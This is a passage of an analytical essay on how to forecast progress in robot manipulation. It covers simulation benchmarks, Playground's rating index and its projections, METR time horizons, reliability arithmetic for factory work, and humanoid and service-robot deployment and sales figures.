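RoboDojo publishes its test layouts so that anyone can reproduce the results, but this also lets developers tune their policies to those layouts. To catch this, the organisers also run each official entry on hidden layouts. Verified entries must also report results from three seeds in simulation, cover all three real robots, and release the trained policy, code and videos. These rules make cheating harder, but a policy can still specialise in RoboDojo's general kind of scene without breaking them. NVIDIA has paused submissions to RoboLab while it revises the process.

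### The same order at different rates of growth

Even if none of these problems existed and a simulator ranked every policy correctly, a forecaster would still not know how fast real robots were improving. The invented figures below show why.

| Date | Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 10% | 10% |
| 2024 | B | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 | C | 30% | 30% |
| 2026 | D | 60% | 25% |
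| 2026 | E | 70% | 30% |
| 2026 | F | 80% | 35% |

At each date, both correlations are a perfect 1 and MMRV is zero. In 2024 the simulated success rates equal the real ones. A forecaster who assumed they would stay equal would expect policy F to succeed 80% of the time in reality, but it succeeds only 35% of the time. In two years, the best simulated success rate has risen by 50 percentage points and the best real one by 5. Pooling all six policies doesn't show the problem very clearly either, since their Pearson correlation is still 0.81.

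Neither Spearman nor Pearson correlation measures how many points of real improvement go with a point of simulated improvement, and that ratio can change as methods change. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the success rates, and Pearson correlation stays the same if we multiply all the real success rates by a positive number or add a constant to them.

*A Practical Recipe* reports that replacing the banana in one REALM task with corn, a carrot and three other objects changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking.

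RoboLab's top entry, a language-model agent called AMP1, succeeds in 86.0% of attempts, about three times π0.5's rate. RoboLab's agreement with RoboArena is a reason to expect a higher-ranked policy to do better on a real robot, at least if it resembles the policies used to establish that agreement. But AMP1 is a different kind of system. Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't imply that it would succeed three times as often as π0.5 on real tasks.

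Some evidence suggests that simulated and real results can rise together. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 did better than π0, which Physical Intelligence had released about six months earlier, both in simulation and on real robots. Zhang and colleagues tracked individual policies through training and found that simulated and real success rates generally rose and fell at the same times. On toy packing, one policy peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and was much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. But the first result covers only a few months of one company's models on one skill, and the second covers single training runs in a purpose-built simulator. A forecast covers years, during which developers may change their methods and learn to tailor them to the benchmark.

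A direct test would run policies from several years on one fixed set of simulated tasks and one fixed set of real tasks, then compare the gains. The real-robot trials needn't be especially slow, since Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 through all 180 of RoboDojo's real attempts in 3.4 hours. The harder part is probably keeping the robots, objects and old policies working for long enough.

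## Forecasts drawn from robot benchmark trends

On 23 November 2026, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* projected that within a year the best system might finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, up from one in ten. The projection extends a trend in Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, which ranks robot-control systems by their results on several benchmarks. Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it benefits from interest in the index. The recent jump in the trend came from general-purpose language models, not from better control algorithms of the kind Dorner tracked.

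### How the index turns scores into ratings

Averaging scores across benchmarks makes little sense when 40% is excellent on one and poor on another. The index instead asks which of two policies scores higher on the same benchmark, and gives each policy a rating R on a scale familiar from chess:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((R_A − R_B) ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and every additional 120 points or so doubles the odds. The choice of 400 is a convention. The formula is the same Bradley-Terry model that RoboArena uses, in different units.

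Odds on this scale multiply. If the odds that B outscores A are 10 to 1, and the odds that C outscores B are 10 to 1, then the odds that C outscores A should be 100 to 1, even if nobody has tested A and C together. This lets researchers compare new models with old ones, but the scale treats skill as a single quantity, so a policy that is good at picking things up and bad at pouring gets one number for both.

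The baseline is π0, the VLA that led the index in October 2024 with a rating of about 1,250. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is rated 2,051, which makes it about a 100-to-1 favorite over π0. Playground found that the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since the start of September.

Odds of 100 to 1 don't measure how much more skilled the better policy is. If π0 completes 5% of a benchmark's tasks, a policy that completes 8% outscores it, and so does one that completes 90%. Playground also reports a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. The second rise was about nine times as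 fast in percentage points per month, so the acceleration isn't just a product of the rating scale.

### A few releases behind the five-week trend

The pace has already changed twice. Playground's figures suggest that the leader's odds doubled every four or five months until August 2025. Over the year to August 2026 they rose 2.4-fold, a doubling every nine and a half months. They then rose more than ninefold in three months.

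Most of that last rise came from two November releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra, which together raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days. In the nine weeks before that, the top rating had risen only 36 points above that of GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. A forecaster who fitted a line from GPT-6 Astra's release to the day before Fable 5.2's would have found a doubling time of about seven months.

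Progress in AI often comes in steps because companies release models a few times a year, and a trend line through many steps can still be useful for forecasting. But twelve weeks of data with three large steps can't show whether the doubling time is five weeks or five months. If the five-week trend continued for another year, the leader's odds against π0 would reach about 140,000 to 1, which no realistic number of tests could distinguish from 10,000 to 1.

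### Language models at the controls

Language models in robotics used to do mainly the planning. Google's SayCan, from 2022, could plan the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the robot. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers then trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). The largest version issued only one to three commands a second.

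GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm without an underlying robotics model, by specifying the positions the gripper should move to. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had produced a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also briefly topped the RoboDojo leaderboard, ahead of π0.5. Its main weakness is that it stops for seconds at a time to work out the next movement, which is too slow for most tasks.

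The researchers Williams interviewed disagreed about where this leads. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought that a single large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

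Language models have also improved quickly at programming robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't work out unaided how to connect to a commercial robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at every task the human participants had completed. The participants were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, and Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

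Coding skill doesn't fully explain why the newest models improved so much. Playground's coding agents control a robot by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation between coding skill and index rating is 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 rates 190 above. Adjusting for a broad measure of general intelligence barely changes those figures.

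GPT-6.2 Astra's average position on 13 coding benchmarks was at the 86th percentile, up from the 79th for GPT-6 Astra, and its robot rating was 317 points higher. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more on coding, to the 84th percentile from Gemini 4 Argon's 64th, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher.

Playground believes that AI companies have started training their models specifically to control robots, but concedes that its public results can't yet establish the cause. If it's right, the implications for a forecast are unclear. The first round of such training may have produced the easy gains, in which case the five-week pace won't last, or the companies may have barely started. Models built only for robots are still improving at the slower two-year pace, and they have had far less training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the largest manipulation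 models are typically trained with about 1% of the computation used for leading models in other fields.

### From a rating to finished tasks

The hardest tasks in Playground's projection come from RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots. The top language model fully finishes about one in ten of them, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in charges for running the model. If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground forecasts that it will finish nine in ten, in about 3 minutes and for about $12 each. If progress returns to the two-year trend, the forecast is about a quarter, with the time and cost per finished task reduced by a factor of about 2.5.

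The time and cost figures follow from a simple formula:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If a finished task costs $115 and takes 30 minutes at a 10% success rate, each attempt costs $11.50 and takes 3 minutes. With the same cost and time per attempt, a finished task would cost $46 and take 12 minutes at a 25% success rate, or cost $12.80 and take 3.3 minutes at 90%. Playground's numbers match these, allowing for rounding.

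The projected robot improves only by failing less often, as Playground says, and doesn't move or compute any faster. The formula also assumes that failures take as long as successes. If many of today's attempts end early because the robot drops something in the first minute, a complete attempt takes longer than three minutes, and the projected times and costs are too low. Falling prices or faster models would have the opposite effect. Neither figure includes the robot or the person who resets the objects after a failure.

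The success rates are harder to check. Playground's summary gives no rule for converting the odds of outscoring π0 into the odds of finishing a task, but its numbers imply one. The odds of success are 1 to 9 at 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold rise. Over the same year, the five-week trend would multiply the odds of outscoring π0 by about 1,350.

| Pace | Rise in odds against π0 in a year | Projected success rate | Success rate if both odds rose equally |
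|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every five weeks | 1,350-fold | About 90% | 99% |
| Doubling every five months | 5.3-fold | About 25% | 37% |

In both projections, each doubling of the odds against π0 multiplies the odds of finishing a task by only 1.5 or 1.6. That is more cautious than assuming that the two rise at the same rate, and it looks realistic given tests that the robotics company XDOF ran on its own benchmark, Ember-0. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold between the two models while the odds on Playground's index rose 6.2-fold, which is a factor of 1.5 per doubling.

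One pair of models is too little evidence to show that the rule will hold for ten more doublings. Under the same rule, the success rate would rise from 10% to only about 16% at the pace of the year to August 2026, which neither projection uses. The projection of "about a quarter" is therefore not pessimistic.

An average score can also rise while some tasks remain unsolved. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on each task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding a number on an abacus.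 But no model got any item of laundry fully into the washing machine, and in 90 episodes the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

A success rate of zero gives forecasters no trend to extend, and it can change abruptly. On Ember-0, no model had spread out a T-shirt in 143 valid attempts before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. XDOF now expects models to saturate the whole benchmark soon. A week after that result, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test built around real jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. Test designers can produce harder exams as fast as models pass the old ones, so anyone forecasting progress on "the hardest tasks" has to name them.

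### METR's comparison across domains

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compares progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its original estimates covered software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended the method to other fields using published benchmark results.

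The method assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. With a β of 0.6, the average on METR's software tasks, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour ones.

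If a benchmark reports results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR finds the h and β that fit them best. Often only an overall score is available, so METR sets β to 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 10 minutes and half take 40, and that a model scores 50%. With a horizon of 20 minutes, the formula gives 65% on the short tasks and 35% on the long ones, which averages to 50%, so METR would estimate a 20-minute horizon. METR also adjusts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests and fits the trend only to models that set a new record.

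Horizons for mathematics, science questions and software were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

The Tesla figure is the only one from outside a benchmark, and METR calculated it differently. Drivers had reported how far their cars went between disengagements, when a person takes over. METR converted the distances into time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the average by 0.69. (If failures occur at a constant rate, once every 100 minutes on average, there is a 50% chance of going 69 minutes without one.) Drivers may use the software mostly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla,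 so the figure doesn't describe the best self-driving cars. Still, the Tesla estimate is the only one based on machines in the physical world, and it shows by far the slowest growth.

METR collected results from RLBench, the suite of short simulated arm tasks, and used the length of each demonstration as the human time, but it drew no conclusion about robot manipulation from them. The method depends on longer tasks being reliably harder, and METR still wanted task-by-task success rates for RLBench, among other data, to check this. METR also warns that a time horizon may mean little where the link between length and difficulty is weak, as may well be the case for household robots. In Artificial Analysis' tests, language models failed every time to put laundry into a machine but often succeeded at playing a short tune on a toy piano, although each task takes a person well under a minute.

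Anyone who borrows a doubling time from another field is therefore guessing, and the forecast depends heavily on the guess. Suppose a household robot has a horizon of one minute today. In five years, its horizon would be more than 500 hours if it doubled every four months, as software horizons were doing, but only eight minutes if it doubled every 20 months.

METR was more optimistic than the Tesla figure alone would justify. It suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes may see exponential growth towards days or weeks within five years, and found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it also noted that benchmark tasks usually take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that researchers may build benchmarks where they expect quick progress. In January 2026, after revising its tasks, METR (2026) again found a doubling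 time of 196 days for the period since 2019. That update and METR's regular estimates concern the software trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### A forecast that came due early

Some robotics forecasts are based on particular chores instead of a fitted curve. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 challenges that he demonstrated himself. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to using a key and hanging up a buttoned dress shirt. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the set was partly a prediction. He expected robots to do some of the bronze-medal tasks within a month or two and the silver and gold ones over the next six months, with the hardest taking up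 to a year and a half.

About three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had done 11 of the 15. Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter or turning a key would require a sense of force. The robots needed only cameras and enough demonstrations. Some of the cameras were on their wrists, close enough to show how the fingers and objects deformed. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, which runs into the 2030s.

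Holson was too pessimistic about whether robots could do the tasks at all, but *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts their average reliability on these challenges at around 52%. In the demonstrations with a key, the robot was about five times slower than a person and was not tested on other locks. Holson warned that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. If he had required 95% success in an unfamiliar house, the challenges would probably still have been open after those three months.

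Physical Intelligence's December 2025 announcement, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, said that language models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. This too was soon outdated, because GPT-6 Astra was painting a bridge nine months later.

Folding laundry and assembling furniture show how much the definition of a task matters. Rivière and Denain count basic laundry as folded if an average person would be satisfied and the robot is at most ten times slower than a human. By February 2026 they considered this validated in the laboratory, with Physical Intelligence reporting 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. They set a tougher standard for flat-pack furniture, requiring the robot to build a piece comparable to a particular IKEA dressing table, without training on that model, in at most four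 times the average human time. In the closest attempt they found, a robot held planks in position while a person did all the screwing, so they placed the task at the early research stage.

### What would make such forecasts testable

Rivière and Denain's definitions specify the task, the speed and what the robot may have seen in training. They describe the present, but adding a date would turn them into good forecasting questions. "Robots will fold laundry by 2028" specifies none of these details. One forecaster could call it true after watching a video, and another could call it false because no robot folds laundry in their own home. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid the robot's weaknesses.

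The required success rate is one of the most important details in a forecast and the easiest to omit. In Epoch AI's example, based on METR's software estimates, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% and, if the fitted curve holds that far, less than a minute at 99%. A forecast that correctly predicts when robots will reach 50% reliability could therefore be years too early for a task that requires 99%.

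The test also has to stay open and unchanged. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that there are many robot benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep adding new models. PolaRiS, for instance, includes only the policies its developers chose when they wrote their paper. Ideally, neither the forecaster nor the robot's maker would run the trials. One outside tester is Robocurve, which Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes as a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks.

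Playground's fast projection could be restated to meet these conditions as a forecast that, by 23 November 2027, some policy will fully complete at least 80% of attempts at the RoboDojo-RC tasks that Playground classed as hardest a year earlier. The policy would get at least 30 attempts per task, each lasting no more than five minutes, with new object positions and no human help. A result near 90% would support the five-week trend, and one near 25% would support the two-year trend.

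The first evidence should be available in less than a year. If the leader's odds keep doubling every five weeks, its rating should reach about 2,360 by late February 2027, compared with about 2,120 at the two-year pace. This check works only if Playground keeps the ratings on the same scale as it adds benchmarks. It would test the trend in the ratings, not the conversion from ratings to finished tasks.

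## From a successful trial to factory and service work

Even if a robot finished nine in ten of a benchmark's hardest tasks, as in Playground's faster projection, a factory manager would still want to know how long each attempt takes, how often somebody has to step in, whether people can safely stand nearby, how much work it is to switch to a new product, and what installation costs. Benchmarks rarely record these things, and even the highest success rate on a benchmark can be far too low for a production line.

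### Failures per shift

The table assumes that a robot at a workstation handles one part every 60 seconds, or 480 parts in an eight-hour shift, and that a person needs two minutes to resolve each failure.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Human help per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 10 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 95% | 24 | 20 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
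| 99.9% | 0.48 | About 17 hours | 1 minute |

At a 95% success rate, one person could look after ten robots at most, and only if no two failed at the same time. Failures are more disruptive on a production line, because one stoppage can hold up every other station. With 20 stations at 95%, a station would fail about once a minute. At 99.9%, a single robot fails about once every two shifts.

A job with more steps is more likely to fail, as BEHAVIOR's long household tasks were. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. To complete 99.9% of ten-step jobs, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.99% on each step.

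High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. A customer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at least that high needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

At one a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. If the robot fails once along the way, the customer needs about 4,700.

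Robot benchmarks run far fewer trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers that tested policies on real robots. The papers usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. By the same reasoning as above, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Ten trials are enough to spot a bad policy, but they can't distinguish a robot that fails every ten minutes from one that fails every other day.

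### Speed and supervision on a picking job

The Physical AI Leaderboard, or PhAIL, measures things that a warehouse manager would care about. A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. The operator doesn't know which model is running. All the models trained on the same demonstrations, about 13 hours of them. PhAIL published these results at its launch in March 2026:

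| Who or what did the picking | Items per hour | Items moved within the time limit | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The best model, π0.5, worked at about 5% of the speed of a person picking by hand. A person steering the same robot worked at a quarter of hand-picking speed because of the arm, the gripper and the awkwardness of remote control, and π0.5 worked at a fifth of that person's speed. A better model could match the person steering without any change to the robot, but matching a person picking by hand would take better hardware or a policy that moves faster than the people it learned from.

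A failure or assist every four minutes would mean 120 interventions per shift, but that figure depends partly on the test's design. A typical run has eight items and lasts at most four minutes, and Arkhangelskiy notes that a longer time limit raises the time between failures but lowers the number of items per hour. Safety stops were much rarer. Operators stopped 4.2% of π0.5's runs and 18.6% of SmolVLA's, in some cases because the robot was pushing a bin off the table or trying to put one bin inside the other. ACT, a smaller model trained from scratch, was slower than π0.5 but had the fewest stops, at 2.0%, an advantage that items per hour alone would not show.

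PhAIL's results also suggest that switching products could be hard. The models averaged 71 spoons an hour after nearly six hours of spoon demonstrations, but only 35 batteries an hour after a little over two hours of battery demonstrations. PhAIL links the difference to the amount of data, but it tested only four kinds of object, so the difference could equally be because spoons are easier to pick up. Still, demonstrating each of a warehouse's 10,000 products for two hours would take one person about ten years. Small changes to the layout also mattered. The share of items GR00T moved was 22 percentage points lower when the camera was on the opposite side from the bin being emptied.

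Robots may be able to do better than these results suggest, because Arkhangelskiy deliberately used each model's default training settings and tested four public models, not companies' private systems or the language models behind the November jump in Playground's index. The results do show what a buyer might get by downloading a leading model and following the instructions. They also show that ranking models is hard, since 165 runs each weren't enough to tell whether π0.5 or GR00T was better.

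### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape at each of 14 tasks for Epoch AI's assessment. They considered reliability, speed, cost and whether the robot could cope with new objects and places.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Food delivery, carrying a person through a building |
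| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Warehouse picking is the most advanced object-handling task. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stores and retrieves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It calls a person when it can't handle something. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Part of Vulcan's safety comes from working in an area closed to people.

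Package sorting had got as far as a convincing demonstration. Figure, a US company, filmed its humanoid for an hour without cuts as it turned parcels so their barcodes faced the right way and moved them between conveyor belts. It handled more than 95% of them correctly, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Sustaining that accuracy for an hour is impressive for a humanoid, but a 95% success rate produces 24 failures per shift in the first table.

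Cable work was much less advanced. In one paper, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. Nobody had shown a robot routing flexible cables inside a cramped PC case. The Chinese battery maker CATL said its humanoids were plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If the claim is right, a robot can do quite difficult cable work once a factory has fixed the product, the position and the order of steps. At one connector a minute, 99% reliability would still mean about five failures per shift.

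Robots in the assessment were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this a secondary problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But in 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours' worth of human work, which is less than one shift, and a robot ten times slower does two hours' worth. The argument works better for household chores such as laundry, where speed matters less.

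Transfer appears to be the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one setting, and hardly any tested it elsewhere. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions among the household tasks. For instance, Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it.

The language models released since then have made robots more adaptable, but not nearly reliable enough for factory work. At the workstation in the first table, GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.2% success rate on XDOF's real-robot tasks would mean 282 failures per shift.

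### Factories and warehouses

According to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Five million were in use, more than double the number seven years earlier.

Electronics and car makers buy a large share of industrial robots. Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China accounted for 59% of the world's installations. Its electronics industry installed 96,400 robots and its car industry 78,900. In the United States, car makers accounted for 13,500 of the roughly 38,000 robots installed, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

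Rivière and Denain point out that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripts or a person's remote commands. A welding arm can repeat the same path thousands of times because engineers have made sure that each car frame arrives in the same place. This lets factories achieve high reliability without a policy that can handle surprises. The method becomes impractical when products change often, because each change means paying for new fixtures and programs.

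IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year after 2026. Its forecasters evidently don't expect better AI to cause a boom in factory robots within three years. They could be wrong, and software could also make existing robots more useful without raising sales. But the number of robots in use has been doubling about every seven years, while sample efficiency in Dorner's simulated tasks doubled every 11 months on average, so the simulated trend has not been a guide to the pace of installation.

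Learned policies are starting to appear in industry, mostly in small numbers. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, a trade site's running news page, reported in early December 2026 that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. That is about one in 2,000 of Amazon's more than a million robots, most of which have limited autonomy. Aeon, Japan's largest retailer, took a similar step in October when it opened a warehouse with more than 90 robots. The site says the warehouse is three to four times as productive as human workers and needs 39 fewer workers.

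Humanoids have a shorter record. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research page. At one tote a minute, that would take a single robot about 208 eight-hour shifts. The sample is large enough to measure reliability very precisely, but the published count doesn't show how many totes Digit dropped or how often a person helped.

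As of late 2026, Digit was due to start work in 2027 at AGCO's farm-equipment factory in Kansas, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Audi was testing humanoids from Agile Robots on a task that the site says is done a million times a day. At that volume, 99.9% reliability would still mean 1,000 failures a day.

The same site reports that AIR, a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI, is 98% reliable in real factories, or about ten failures per shift at one part a minute. AIR also learns from demonstrations, given by people who steer it remotely from its first day, so the reliability figure may include some human help. The closest thing to a simulation-trained competitor is SkildAI, which trains its model on simulations of many different robot bodies. Its robot can put earbuds into their charging case, but Rivière and Denain found that it was at least three times slower than a person,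 and they found no evidence that it could do the same with other objects.

It's unclear how much factories would gain from better robot hands. Rivière and Denain describe one view that manufacturers have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, which leaves few jobs where dexterity is the only obstacle to automation. On the opposing view, cheap general-purpose robots would help smaller firms that can't afford a custom production line. If the second view is right, the gains would appear first at firms that currently own no robots.

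### Delivery, cleaning and other service work

Service robots mostly move around and carry things. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries another IFR release, puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, mostly machines that guide visitors or display information, came second, and cleaning robots came third. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

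Robots can tolerate larger errors when moving around than when handling objects. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. They also find that simulation transfers more reliably to navigation than to manipulation. By early 2026 Uber Eats had used wheeled delivery robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and Just Eat was using four-legged ones in the UK. Wing and Zipline were delivering by drone in a few American cities. All these services covered small areas, and the wheeled robots occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

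Rivière and Denain describe the robots behind commercial delivery, warehouse picking and underwater work as mostly purpose-built systems. The four-legged delivery robots are the most likely to have benefited from the research behind the old benchmarks, since training in simulation had become the standard way to teach such robots to walk. But they also need a route, a way to recognise traffic and human help when they get stuck. The best four-legged robots also run for only about two hours on a battery, compared with 10 to 20 for wheeled ones.

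Driverless taxis are the best-known robots that work at scale, though they operate within limited areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. METR estimated that the reliability of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction in failures, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success, would take about five and a half years.

Some of the best evidence for learned policies that handle objects comes from commercial laundry. In a 24-hour run, Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company puts this at about 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would have taken about a minute, which suggests that the folds were elaborate or the human pace was slow. In a commercial laundry, the company's robot then folded over 200,000 towels in three months,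 and 99% passed the quality check.

A robot that folds 200,000 towels with a 1% failure rate will fold 2,000 of them badly, but it could still be worth deploying because somebody can refold a towel in seconds. A connector that comes loose inside a battery pack is far more expensive. The reliability a robot needs therefore depends on what a failure costs, so a forecaster should expect robots to reach laundries sooner than assembly lines, even if the movements are equally hard.

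Office cleaning is more varied work. Loki Robotics says its robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in corporate buildings for more than six months. They can carry a trash bag out of a building by lift, though about ten times slower than a person, and many unusual situations needed a remote operator.

### Who buys humanoids

Humanoid sales are still a small base for a forecast, although they are growing much faster than sales of other robots. Counts also vary with the definition. IFR counted about 7,000 for 2025, including only robots taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. Omdia, a market-research firm, counted about 13,000 of all sizes, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Even the larger count is only about 2% of that year's industrial robot installations.

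Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). GDN Online reports another firm's count of about 19,100. Chinese companies made over 97% of the robots shipped in that half-year. By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures published in HumanoidMegaHub.

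Many buyers of humanoid robots don't plan to use them as workers. AgiBot, the market leader in 2025, concentrates on commercial and industrial customers, but Unitree, in second place, sells widely to research, education and consumer buyers, according to CGTN (2026). Figure, Agility and Tesla, whose factory plans get much of the attention in the West, shipped between 150 and 500 robots each.

Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* lists entertainment, data production, manufacturing, visitor guidance and warehousing among the main uses of humanoids in 2025. Data production means recording demonstrations to help robots develop new skills, so a sale for this purpose doesn't show that robots already have those skills. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot can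 greet visitors without handling anything.

Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and data collection as uses of humanoid robots over the next five years, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. The IFR is more cautious. According to its release, as reported by LiveNews.co.nz, most current uses remain specialised and often need remote operation, and humanoids lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

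### Better models, better hands and cheaper installation

People who expect models to close the gap soon can cite how much general training already helps. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data per task for most of Holson's household challenges. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded. The Toyota Research Institute found that a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, based on 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones.

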